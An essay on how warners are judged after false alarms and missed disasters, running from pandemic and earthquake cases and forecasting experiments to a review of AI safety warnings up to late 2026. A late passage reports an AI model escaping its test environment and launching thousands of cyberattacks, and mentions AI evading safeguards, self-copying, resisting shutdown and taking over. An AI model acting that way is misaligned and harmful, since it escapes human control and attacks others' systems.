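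*23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds* (Ireland, 2025) reports the inquiry's best-known estimate, that locking down a week sooner could have prevented 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave. *Government failures in early pandemic response cost 23,000 lives, inquiry finds* (Tanner, 2025) describes this as a 48% reduction, which implies about 48,000 first-wave deaths in total.

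Arab News' *UK Covid inquiry says thousands of lives could have been saved* makes clear that the 23,000 figure, like the 510,000, comes from a model of something that did not happen. Imperial researchers, including Ferguson, had published almost the same estimate in 2021. Anyone who dismisses the 510,000 because it came from a model has the same reason to doubt the 23,000.

Both charges can be true. A government might act too late and then too harshly, and the inquiry's chair thought that earlier restrictions could have made the lockdown shorter. But the critics who blame experts for exaggerating are usually not the ones who blame governments for waiting, and each group relies on the part of the record that supports its view.

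The inquiry's comparison assumes a lockdown starting on 16 March, the day Ferguson's team published its projections. Judging ministers fairly requires knowing what information they had by then, which the number of deaths in July cannot show. They knew that Italy had locked down the whole country a week earlier, and Ferguson's group had been advising them for weeks. Hallett's finding that governments failed to grasp the scale of the threat is a criticism of their judgement, and it would stand even if the 23,000 estimate were much too high. Dunton (2025) reports in *Covid Inquiry* that the inquiry also recognized the "extreme pressure" on decision-makers.

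#### Trust in health experts since 2020

In American polls, trust in scientists fell after the first months of the pandemic. The Pew Research Center found that 87% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists in April 2020, 73% in October 2023 and 76% a year later. Almost all of the lasting fall was among Republicans, whose confidence fell from 85% to 66% between 2020 and 2024, while Democrats' fell from 91% to 88%.

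If people had judged scientists only by how the pandemic turned out, trust in scientists should have fallen by similar amounts among supporters of both parties. Democrats and Republicans may have been judging different results, since Republicans were more likely to see school closures and lockdowns as the real disaster. They may also have been following their own politicians.

Trust in particular agencies has also changed for other reasons. KFF, a health research organization, found that 63% of Americans trusted the CDC for reliable information about vaccines in September 2023, but only 47% did in January 2026. Between those polls, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, had become health secretary and changed the agency's advice, and many Democrats had stopped trusting it. None of these polls asked whether experts had warned too much or too little, so they can't show what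 people blamed experts for.

### Accountability ping-pong

Tetlock and Mellers, in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011), describe how this kind of blame affects its targets. They write about American intelligence agencies, but their argument applies to anyone who has to decide when to raise an alarm.

Analysts who predict which dictatorships are about to collapse face the same trade-off between false alarms and missed events as the tornado forecasters who raised their warning threshold in 2012. Some stable governments look shaky and some doomed ones look secure, so if two analysts are equally skilled, the one with the lower threshold for warning will usually raise more false alarms and miss fewer collapses.

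Critics who punish only the latest mistake push an agency's threshold for warning back and forth. An agency blamed for missing an attack warns more readily and eventually raises a false alarm. Once it has a reputation for false alarms, it demands more evidence and becomes more likely to miss the next attack. Tetlock and Mellers call this "accountability ping-pong". Neither change makes the analysts better at telling real dangers from false ones.

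In the paper's main example, critics first blamed American agencies for failing to piece together the evidence before the attacks of 11 September 2001, then blamed them for inferring too much from the evidence when they said that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The model predicts that agencies blamed over Iraq would next become too slow to warn, but the paper does not show that this happened. One pair of errors also cannot prove that blame for the first caused the second, since political pressure could explain the mistake about Iraq.

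Politicians have their own reasons to keep blaming agencies for both missed threats and false alarms. Few want to admit that they would accept any risk of missing a radioactive bomb in an American city, but an agency that accepted no such risk would have to tolerate an unlimited number of false alarms. Tetlock and Mellers also suspect that some politicians find intelligence useful while in power but benefit from attacking it when they are not.

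Agencies can protect themselves from blame by giving vague warnings. When an analyst writes that something "could" happen, one reader may understand a 20% chance and another 80%, and nobody can prove the analyst wrong. Sencer's "strong possibility" was similarly vague, though he seems to have used it to persuade his superiors, not to protect himself.

Health officials have sometimes been blamed for overreacting to one outbreak and for acting too late in another. American officials failed to get vaccine out in time for the pandemics of 1957 and 1968, and several of the people who met about the 1976 swine flu outbreak at Fort Dix had spent years working out how to do better. After the 1976 vaccination programme collapsed, health secretary Joseph Califano went back to recommending vaccine only for people at high risk, with no federal campaign, and an epidemic of a different flu strain then took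 officials by surprise. WHO was accused of overreacting to the 2009 flu pandemic. In 2014, it knew about the Ebola outbreak in West Africa by March but did not declare an emergency until August, and an independent panel criticized the delay.

But these cases are years apart and often involve different people. WHO had also lost staff and money before the Ebola outbreak. Nobody has shown that officials in London hesitated in March 2020 because of what critics had said about 2009.

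### Blame for reassurance

The trial of the L'Aquila earthquake experts was mainly about whether they had falsely reassured residents. Small tremors had shaken the town for months when the experts met there on 31 March 2009, six days before the earthquake. Bernardo De Bernardinis, the government official among them, told a television interviewer that the tremors were a good sign because they released energy, which has no scientific basis, and agreed that residents could relax with a glass of wine. Relatives testified that people who would normally have slept outdoors after a tremor had stayed in bed and died. The scientists had called a large earthquake unlikely but not impossible, which was a sound estimate. After the disaster, the first court convicted everyone at the meeting. In 2014 appeal judges distinguished the scientists' forecast from De Bernardinis's false statement, clearing the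 scientists and cutting his sentence from six years to two. The supreme court upheld both rulings.

### Judgement or result

Critics found real faults in all these cases, so the blame was not simply outcome bias. Sencer oversold a danger, WHO kept secrets, De Bernardinis gave false comfort, and British ministers were slow to see what was coming. But most of these faults existed before anyone knew the result, and they drew much less attention then. Journalists did question Ford's programme from the start, and CBS reported within hours that some experts privately thought it unwise, but Sencer kept his job until the epidemic had failed to appear.

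If a deadly swine flu had swept the country that winter, hardly anyone would have complained that Sencer had not given the president a probability. People would probably have praised his memo as decisive and asked why Alexander had wanted to wait. Sencer's faults would have been the same either way, but the outcome determined whether he lost his job over them.

Experts whose faults had no visible consequences mostly escaped blame. The WHO got credit for waiting in 1976, when it had little choice, and the flu epidemic that surprised American officials the following year did little harm to Califano's reputation. Nobody connects the deaths in an ordinary flu season with a decision. The three deaths in Pittsburgh were unrelated to the vaccine, but they happened close together, after the same injection, and where television crews could cover them.

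The penalty also depended on the kind of error. Sencer lost his post over an unnecessary programme, whereas the L'Aquila experts faced prison. Fear of blame for a missed disaster had pushed the officials of 1976 to act, as they imagined a pandemic arriving while the vaccine was still in the refrigerator. Caviola and colleagues found the opposite, a reluctance to warn, but their participants were mostly private individuals, while Sencer's agency was responsible for preventing epidemics. People seem to fear blame for a false alarm when nobody expects them to speak, and for a missed disaster when it is their job to prevent it.

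Formal reviews came closest to judging the decisions rather than their outcomes. Neustadt and Fineberg asked what Sencer could have known in March, Fineberg's committee asked the same about WHO, and the Italian appeal judges asked what each defendant had said. These reviews took one to five years, and by then Sencer had lost his job and the public had already formed its opinion.

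## Do careful wording and public track records protect a warner?

David Sencer refused on principle to give politicians a probability in 1976, and other experts avoid figures because they expect critics to hold a number against them. But researchers who study forecasting mostly recommend giving the probability as a number and letting people check the record later. Psychologists have tested the advice about numbers in experiments, and a large forecasting tournament has begun to show the benefits and limits of a checked record.

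### Numbers or words

Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2018), in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, gave 291 people a story about an erupting volcano. A volcanologist estimated how likely the lava was to travel 3.5 kilometres. Depending on the group, the estimate read "unlikely", "20% likelihood", "unlikely (20% likelihood)" or "20% likelihood (unlikely)". Participants rated how knowledgeable and trustworthy the volcanologist seemed, both before and after learning that the lava had gone further than 3.5 kilometres.

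The volcanologist's credibility fell in all four groups after the lava arrived. It fell least for "20% likelihood" and most for "unlikely". "Unlikely (20% likelihood)" also did significantly worse than the number alone. Some loss of trust is fair, because the lava's arrival is mild evidence that 20% was too low. But that evidence is the same however the volcanologist words a 20% estimate.

People don't interpret "unlikely" and a numerical probability as the same estimate, though. Jenkins and colleagues describe experiments in which people looked at a chart of past outcomes and completed the sentence "It is unlikely that the floodwater will extend __ km". They tended to choose a distance greater than any on the chart, as if "unlikely" meant "never". Someone who understands the word that way has reason to feel misled if an "unlikely" flood happens.

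Psychologists explain this by directionality, the way a phrase draws attention either to an event happening or to its not happening. "Unlikely" and "doubtful" focus people on the event not happening, while "a chance" and "possible" focus them on it happening, even if the speaker has the same probability in mind. A low percentage is more ambiguous, but it leans towards the event happening. Jenkins and Harris (2018) tested this directly in *Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty* and found that people judged a forecast less correct when its wording had focused on the outcome that did not occur.

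#### When the unlikely event doesn't happen

In all three of Jenkins and colleagues' experiments on volcanoes, fires and floods, the unlikely event happened. For most people who warn of unlikely disasters, the disaster doesn't happen. Collins and Mandel tested both outcomes, although with a stock forecast instead of a disaster warning. In their first experiment, 258 people read a financial adviser's forecast that a stock was "unlikely" to rise substantially, had "about a 20% chance" of doing so, was "likely" to, or had "about a 70% chance". They imagined acting on the forecast, learned what the stock did, and rated the adviser's accuracy, the credit or blame the adviser deserved, and how much they would trust the adviser in future.

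Collins and Mandel called a forecast accurate if the more probable outcome happened, so the 20% forecast counted as accurate when the stock fell. Accurate forecasts averaged 6.97 for credibility and inaccurate ones 3.92. The wording had a smaller effect, which depended on the outcome.

| Forecast | What happened | Which wording kept more credibility |
|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely" or "20% chance" | The stock rose | The number |
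| "Unlikely" or "20% chance" | The stock fell | The word |
| "Likely" or "70% chance" | Either | No clear difference |

A second experiment with 601 people showed the same pattern. In an earlier study, Jenkins and colleagues also found that using numbers did not protect a warner when a "likely" event failed to happen.

These results suggest that if the street in the river town stays dry, a hydrologist who said a flood was "unlikely" will probably look better than one who said there was a 20% chance. But "unlikely" is also a weaker warning. A shopkeeper who hears it will probably leave the stock downstairs, even though 20% is far above the threshold for moving it.

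In the first stock experiment, the outcome made a large difference to the adviser's credibility in every group except the one that read "about a 20% chance". That group rated the adviser much the same whether the stock rose or fell. A fair judge would do something similar, because one result is weak evidence of whether a 20% forecast was sound. So a warner who uses numbers gets somewhat less praise after a non-event and somewhat less blame after a disaster.

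#### Keeping the forecast apart from the advice

In their second experiment, Collins and Mandel also asked participants how clearly the adviser had recommended buying or not buying the stock, although the adviser had made no recommendation. How credible participants found the adviser depended strongly on whether the recommendation they had inferred turned out well. After allowing for that, the gap between the stated probability and the outcome made practically no difference, even for participants who had read the probability as a number.

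This is why Collins and Mandel want experts to keep their advice separate from the forecast. The hydrologist could say there is a 10% chance of a flood by Sunday, and then that moving the stock is worth it because it costs $1,000 and a flood would cost $100,000. A resident who thinks the move was a waste after a dry weekend then has to say whether the forecast or the advice was wrong.

Neither stock experiment tested this format, because the adviser never gave explicit advice. The closest evidence comes from the road-salting game, in which seeing the probability of frost made students more willing to follow the advice, even through dozens of false alarms. But the students got no reasons with the advice and could lose only some money in a game.

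In the second stock experiment, participants gave 48% on average when asked what percentage best captured "unlikely". Hardly anyone uses the word to mean an even chance, so some participants may have misunderstood the question or the scenario, which is also a reason to treat the results with care.

#### Credibility and action

Jenkins and colleagues also asked participants whether to evacuate a city three kilometres from the volcano. After learning that the lava had passed the predicted distance, participants imagined that two years had gone by and the volcanologist had issued the same forecast again. On a scale from 1 ("definitely should evacuate today") to 5 (definitely not), the average answer fell from 2.67 before participants knew how far the lava would go to 2.06 afterwards, a shift towards evacuating. The choice did not depend on whether the forecast used words or numbers.

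So people became slightly more willing to evacuate in response to a volcanologist they now trusted less. Many explained that it was better to be safe than sorry, and Jenkins and colleagues point out that evacuating had no downside for them. In the next two experiments, the researchers asked people how much they would pay for home insurance against a forest fire or a flood. People offered more after the disaster, again regardless of the wording. A warner concerned mainly about reputation has reason to choose words carefully, but these experiments give little sign that the wording changes what listeners do next.

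### Ranges and silence about probability

Dieckmann (2007), in *Communicating Risk in Intelligence Forecasts*, tested whether leaving out the probability protects intelligence analysts from blame. He gave 81 people, mostly students, accounts of terrorist attacks that had just happened. In one, a bomb on a passenger ship in New York had killed more than 900 people. Each participant then read four reports that analysts had written about the threats three weeks earlier. One gave no probability, and the others put the chance of an attack at 1%, 5% or 10%.

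Leaving out the probability did not protect the analysts from blame, which averaged 4.67 on an eleven-point scale for reports without a number and 4.66 for reports with one. Among the reports with numbers, blame fell a little as the stated chance rose, from 5.00 at 1% to 4.43 at 10%. That drop was reasonable, since the 10% estimate was closer to what happened.

Participants also showed a strong hindsight bias. People who had seen the analysts put the chance of the attack at 1% said, on average, that they would have put it at 43% if they had read the report beforehand. People who read similar reports without knowing of any attack gave much lower figures. An analyst who had honestly estimated 1% therefore faced readers who believed they would have thought the attack much more likely.

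Dieckmann then compared three ways of giving the number: "the probability is 5%", "we are 5% sure", and a best estimate with a range, such as 5% with a low of 1% and a high of 10%. Sources that gave a range were rated 6.55 for credibility, against 5.23 and 5.77 for the other two. They also drew less blame, 4.14 against 5.05 and 4.78, though that difference could easily be chance. A published paper, *The effects of presenting imprecise probabilities in intelligence forecasts* (Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic, 2010), also reports that ranges tended to bring less blame and more credibility in hindsight.

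Jenkins and colleagues expected to confirm this but could not. In one experiment with 243 people, a forecast of "10–30% likelihood" lost about as much credibility as one of "20% likelihood" after the fire or flood happened. In another with 246, the width of the range made no significant difference. Their groups were larger than Dieckmann's, which had only 27 people each, so the advantage of ranges may not be real. It may also depend on his format, which gave a best estimate inside the range and so perhaps looked more careful.

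None of these experiments measured how hard ranges are to check against results. A range such as "1–30%" has no Brier score until someone chooses a point inside it, and a forecaster can defend a wide enough range after almost any run of results. Giving a best estimate with the range avoids the problem, because readers can score the best estimate.

These experiments also leave out false alarms. Dieckmann studied only attacks that happened, reasonably assuming that a forecast attack that never comes gets less attention. If he is right, intelligence analysts have less to fear from false alarms than from surprise attacks. But analysts' reports are usually secret, while a public warning may close schools or empty a town, which people notice whether or not the disaster comes.

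### Hedging or confidence

People commonly take a forecaster's confidence as a sign of expertise, a habit psychologists call the confidence heuristic. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that this depends on the listener. People who did badly on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong, thought highly confident advisers more expert. People who did well tended to see high confidence as a sign of incompetence and preferred moderate confidence, unless certainty seemed justified.

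Palmeira and Heath also found that advisers who made several predictions looked more expert if their confidence varied. Advisers could even gain by being less confident on average, as long as some predictions were much firmer than others. Listeners seem to take the variation as a sign that the adviser can tell a strong case from a weak one. A hydrologist can show this by saying 2% one weekend and 40% the next. Someone who warns about a single catastrophe and always gives it 10% would need to make forecasts about other things to show it.

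Whether forecasters describe themselves or the situation as uncertain may also matter. Lohre (2020) found that admitting personal uncertainty lowered people's opinion of a speaker's competence more than describing the situation as uncertain. Dieckmann's participants, however, blamed analysts about equally for "we are 5% sure" and "the probability is 5%".

#### The dispute among AI safety advocates

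AI safety campaigners disagree about whether to hedge their warnings. Some say anyone who predicts when dangerous AI will arrive should stress how uncertain the date is and present proposed laws as protection against a possible catastrophe, not a certain one. They accept that confident warnings have advantages, but think the loss of credibility after a wrong prediction would outweigh them. Some also suggest making fewer and less specific forecasts, and working instead on plans in case dangerous AI arrives soon.

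Others reply that caveats do not win urgent political action, because politicians do not talk about emergencies that way. They think overconfidence damages a warner's credibility mainly with technical experts, while the people who now matter are voters and lawmakers. One advocate, who puts the chance of disaster from superhuman AI at around 90%, says so openly because many people seem willing to take the risk when they hear "only 10%". This advocate expects to be accused of crying wolf if humanity survives, and is willing to accept that.

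People in this dispute confuse two kinds of hedging. Saying 10% because you believe 10% is being honest about the odds, whereas adding qualifications to a figure is a matter of style. An advocate who believes 90% isn't exaggerating by saying 90%. A campaigner who believes 10% but says 90% to get attention is crying wolf and will lose credibility. After one predicted disaster fails to happen, a fair judge should lose hardly any trust in a warner who said 10%, but most of it in one who said 90%.

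The claim that only experts punish overconfidence looks wrong, because ordinary Americans and Canadians in Collins and Mandel's experiments rated the adviser much lower when a "likely" or "70%" forecast failed. The claim that low figures discourage action has better support, since even people who had lived through tornadoes said they wouldn't take shelter at a 10% chance. A campaigner who thinks 10% is reason enough for a new law has to argue for that separately from the forecast, as Collins and Mandel recommend. None of the experiments measured whether hedged warnings move legislators, so that part of the dispute remains a matter of opinion.

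### Scored records

The suggestion to make fewer and vaguer forecasts conflicts with Grace's proposal, in *how much should the ideal person cry wolf*, to score the predictions of people and of whole movements. One reader pointed out that, under such scoring, a warner who wants to be believed would do best to give no timetable, since nobody can prove an undated prediction wrong. Another answered that audiences learn nothing from such a warner. Many people say a wolf will attack eventually, the second reader noted, and they rarely get credit when one does.

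In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that comes close to what Grace has in mind. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) took part in this Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament over four months. They made forecasts on topics ranging from the price of green hydrogen to human extinction, and they earned rewards for accuracy and for persuading one another. The experts gave much higher estimates of extinction risk from AI than the superforecasters did, and months of argument did not bring the two groups together.

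The institute hoped that the short-term questions would show whom to believe about the long term. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

Both groups had expected much slower AI progress than occurred. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome on four questions. The first three concern language models' scores on standard tests.

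| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts look clearly better than the superforecasters on these four questions, but a single surprise, that language models improved faster than expected, explains all four results. If the questions were independent, the results would be about 65 times as probable on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters'. Because they share a cause, the true ratio is probably much closer to what one question would give, which is two or three.

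The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, and superforecasters 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, so they were more accurate only where change was fast. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

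#### Whether accuracy separated the worried from the unworried

When the institute compared each participant's short-term accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks, every correlation was close to zero, and the best forecasters were about as worried about extinction as the worst.

This gives warners modest protection. For this group at least, a critic can no longer say that people who fear catastrophe are simply bad at forecasting. But the warners can't claim that their record supports their fears. The experts' better results on AI are evidence that AI is advancing quickly, and someone who expects fast progress may still expect it to go well.

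The tournament also shows how a short record can mislead. Individual participants did not beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended current trends. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or things that change slowly. On such questions, a sceptic will look better than an honest warner until something dramatic happens. Thirty-eight answers, some of them linked, on several subjects are too few to test anyone's estimate of extinction risk.

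More questions will be answered in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who made the dangers of superintelligence widely known, will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Either result will again be about the speed of AI progress, and only indirectly about its dangers.

#### Scoring a movement

Scoring a movement's track record is harder than scoring a person's, because someone has to decide whose predictions to count. AI safety advocates point out that their coalition is broad and that its members worry for different reasons and expect different things. The movement's score could therefore depend on whether a critic picked its most careless statements or a supporter picked its most careful ones.

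In the tournament, the median of everyone's forecasts on each question was far more accurate than the typical individual, by about one standard deviation. A movement could be judged more fairly if it published dated median forecasts from a fixed list of members before anyone knew the results. That would stop critics from judging the movement by its loudest member and stop the movement from disowning its failures afterwards.

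A good track record helps a warner only if people look at it. People in tornado-prone areas estimated their forecasters' false alarm ratio mostly from how much they trusted the forecasters. One of Grace's readers was surprised that people who make millions on prediction markets by forecasting military events do not seem to get prestigious consulting jobs. In Collins and Mandel's study, participants paid almost no attention to accuracy once they had judged whether the advice had worked.

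Jenkins and colleagues, Collins and Mandel, and Dieckmann all described forecasters without a history, so their experiments can't show whether a track record would change how people judge a warner. An experimenter could show half the participants a warner's well-calibrated record of forty earlier warnings, tell all of them that no disaster followed the forty-first, and compare how the two halves rate the warner.

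## Which AI warnings have failed so far?

A warning can only become a false alarm if it named an event and a date, and the date has passed. Few warnings about AI meet these conditions. Even so, in December 2024 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist for the *New York Times*, told a panel at the newspaper's DealBook Summit that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem". He thought people were starting to discount their predictions because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world".

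### A search for failed predictions

A few weeks after Roose spoke, an AI safety advocate looked for the predictions he might have had in mind. The advocate read several published versions of the complaint, including Roose's, and found that none cited a failed prediction. Some cited calls for regulation instead. The advocate then asked on Twitter for any specific prediction of an AI catastrophe that had since proved false, and received none that qualified.

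The replies turned up some mistakes. In 2023 The Future Society, a think tank, proposed strict controls on models trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, although Meta had already released Llama 2, a model above that threshold, for anyone to download. The protest group StopAI reportedly claimed that every model above the same threshold risked causing extinction, then removed the claim from its website. The advocate could not confirm this but thought it plausible, and called it the most straightforward example of crying wolf.

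The search is better evidence that critics don't cite failed predictions than that no failed predictions exist. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, most of the advocate's followers already worried about AI, and the advocate alone decided which replies counted. A search for refuted predictions also misses people who decline to make predictions that could be refuted. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, has repeatedly declined to say when. The advocate admitted that declining to give a date could look either honest or evasive.

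The advocate will accept that the movement as a whole cried wolf if no AI capable of disempowering humanity has appeared within ten years, by early 2035.

### What each warning claimed

Several warners have since given dates. The table lists the best-known warnings and where each stood in December 2026.

| Warning | Claim | Stated probability | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on its text generator GPT-2, February 2019 | People might misuse the full version | None | None | No strong evidence of misuse by November 2019 |
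| Open letter, March 2023 | Labs should pause training of systems stronger than GPT-4 for six months | None | None | Proposal |
| Statement on extinction, May 2023 | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | None | None | Proposal |
| The Future Society, 2023 | Models above 10²³ operations need strict controls | None | None | Proposal; models passed the line without catastrophe |
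| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel-winning AI pioneer, 2023 | AI will become smarter than people | None | 2028 to 2043 | Not yet due |
| *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, April 2025 | Superintelligence arrives around the end of 2027 and, in one of two endings, kills humanity in 2030 | None for the whole story | 2027 and 2030 | Not yet due; dates since revised |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, May 2025 | AI could remove half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% | "Could" | May 2026 to May 2030 | Not yet due; US unemployment is 4.0% |
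| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | People building AI believe it could kill everyone | None | End of the decade | Colleagues confirmed the belief; the danger is not yet due |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | AI will kill all humans | Above 10% | September 2036 | Not yet due |
| Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, November 2026 | AI will take over | "High" | November 2029 | Not yet due |

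### GPT-2

The warning about GPT-2 comes closest to being a false alarm. OpenAI worried that people would use the program to produce fake news and spam, so in February 2019 it published only a small version, about a twelfth the size of the full one. Newspapers reported that OpenAI thought the program too dangerous to release. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the company then released a medium version in May, a large one in August and the full one in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps between releases left time to weigh the risks and benefits as the models grew.

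By November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The staged release probably doesn't explain this, because several outsiders had replicated the model in whole or in part during the year. One of them, Conor Leahy, announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI.

OpenAI's caution about this model therefore looks unnecessary now, but OpenAI never predicted a disaster. In August, it still planned to publish the full version within a few months, and said only that misuse of the previous version might change its plans. The delay also had little downside. Other researchers lost about nine months' access to one program, so even a small chance of harm could justify it.

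The greater harm was to OpenAI's reputation. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had released a language model in stages, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the staged release as practice, saying that the field would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that somebody had to create them. But critics still cite GPT-2 as proof that AI researchers exaggerate.

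OpenAI also said in 2019 that people would be more likely to misuse text generators as their output became more reliable and coherent. That forecast has held up. Since 2024 the company has regularly published reports about scammers and propagandists it has caught using its models.

### Proposals that critics read as predictions

Labs ignored the open letter of March 2023 and released systems far more powerful than GPT-4 without a catastrophe. Neither the letter nor the extinction statement predicted that the next model would be catastrophic, although critics treat the lack of a catastrophe as a refutation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz mocked this mistake with an imaginary villager who sees no wolves, asks why anyone would post a boy to watch the sheep, and tells people to stop crying wolf.

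Critics can still fault a proposal. Anyone who proposes an expensive precaution now must think that the risk already exceeds the cost-loss threshold or that the precaution will take time to prepare. The letter's signers could have thought that the next models might do great harm, or that labs needed six months to agree on safety rules before more dangerous models arrived. The harmless models that followed count slightly against the first reason and barely against the second.

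The computing threshold is easier to fault. The Future Society wanted developers to pause or withdraw models above 10²³ operations unless they could prove them "absolutely trustworthy". People were already using Llama 2 without disaster, so readers could see in 2023, without hindsight, that the line was too low. One defender of computing thresholds recalled that most of those proposed at the time would have triggered liability rules, not bans.

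### Warnings that are not yet due

Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak more freely about AI's risks. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Hinton had previously thought general AI was decades away. Hinton's new estimate of 5 to 20 years can't fail before 2043, but critics were accusing him of crying wolf by the end of 2024.

Hinton has also put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10–20%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Elon Musk has put it as high as 20%, and that Amodei sees a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Nobody can score these figures without a date, and Amodei's would also need a definition of "really badly".

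#### Jobs

Amodei's warning about jobs can be tested by seeing whether US unemployment reaches 10% by May 2030. The rate was 4.0% in November 2026, as HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. It would have to rise by about 0.14 percentage points a month for three and a half years. Unemployment rose faster than that in the recession of 2008–09, so the warning could still come true.

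So far, though, companies have blamed few job losses on AI. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* reports that the investment bank counted 208,000 such layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026, in a labour force of about 170 million. The count leaves out graduates who were never hired, though a loss of entry-level jobs would probably begin with them. Amodei said only that this loss "could" happen, so anyone judging his warning in 2030 will have to guess whether he meant a 10% or a 60% chance.

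#### A scenario with a date in its title

*AI 2027* tells a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research. The writers thought 2027 was the most likely year for superintelligence, but their median dates, by which they thought it as likely as not to have arrived, were later. At the end of 2025 they pushed back their estimated date for fully automated coding by a few years. If superintelligence has not arrived by January 2028, some readers will call the forecast a failure because the title led them to expect it in 2027.

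A long scenario is very likely to be wrong somewhere. If it has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole scenario has only about an 11% chance of coming true. Scoring the dates that Kokotajlo and his colleagues gave for particular steps is fairer than judging the scenario as a whole. The score should include both their old dates and their new ones, because forecasters could otherwise avoid ever being wrong by replacing each date with a later one before it passes.

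#### The warnings of autumn 2026

The three most recent warnings sound alike but make different claims. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to a transcript from the public television station TPT. He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. These are claims about what people think, and some of his colleagues soon confirmed them. Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the account "broadly accurate". Another colleague, Samuel Marks, wrote that employees are generally more worried the more senior they are, according to TechCentral.ie's *So, we’re back to ‘AI killing us all’*.

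Coxon's own prediction was conditional. According to the Daily Wire, he warned in a Fox News interview that self-improving AI might be able to seize control of the world by the end of the decade unless people slow its development. The absence of a takeover by 2030 wouldn't refute him if governments had slowed development, or if AI had become able to take over but hadn't done so.

Hubinger gave the clearest forecast, a chance above 10% that AI kills all humans within ten years. If a 10% risk stayed steady over the decade, the chance of this happening in the first three months would be about 0.3%. The fact that it didn't happen in autumn 2026 is therefore almost no evidence against his forecast.

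In September, Christiano warned that people would permanently lose control of a superintelligence if they built one without better safety methods. In November he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'*. His deadline is closer than Hubinger's, but his probability is vaguer. If he meant 50% and no takeover has happened by November 2029, a neutral judge's trust in him should fall to about a third. If he meant 10%, it should fall by less than three percentage points.

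The warnings from Coxon and Christiano and the darker ending of *AI 2027* all have deadlines between November 2029 and the end of 2030. If none of the predictions has come true by then, critics will be able to cite three failures, but because all three are about the same danger, they should count as little more than one.

### Warnings that have partly come true

Some warnings described steps toward a disaster. Axios lists several that researchers fear, including a system that evades its safeguards, copies itself or resists shutdown. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls* that in July 2026 a new OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and carried out more than 17,000 cyberattacks. Lichtenberg counts two escaped models and reports that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies then signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools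 for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

Jones wrote in October that the industry constantly feared loss of control, and that none of its alarms had come to pass. This was already wrong on a small scale, because a model had broken out of a test in July. Breaking out of a test is far from taking over the world, and it shows only that the containment was too weak for that model. But the people who gave these warnings had said that escapes would come before anything worse, so the event should raise trust in them somewhat.

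People who warned about AI and expected fast progress have also predicted well, as the forecasting tournament showed, but their record is better evidence about how soon powerful AI will arrive than about what it will do.

### Reassurances by the same rules

Anyone who judges the people who gave warnings should also judge those who told the public not to worry. Some reassurances have held up. Etzioni was right to doubt the fuss over GPT-2. In 2008, a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a giant physics experiment near Geneva, because he feared it would create a black hole. Physicists correctly replied that it was safe.

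Some reassurances about what AI could not do have proved wrong. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in an interview that no model trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots could correctly say what happens to the object. The superforecasters also misjudged how soon AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, but their error was smaller because they gave it a low probability rather than ruling it out.

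In October 2026 Jones said there was no evidence of recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI helps to build better AI. A month later METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably explained most of the speed-up. This is evidence for the first stage of the runaway process that Hubinger fears, but not for the runaway process itself, because people still direct the research.

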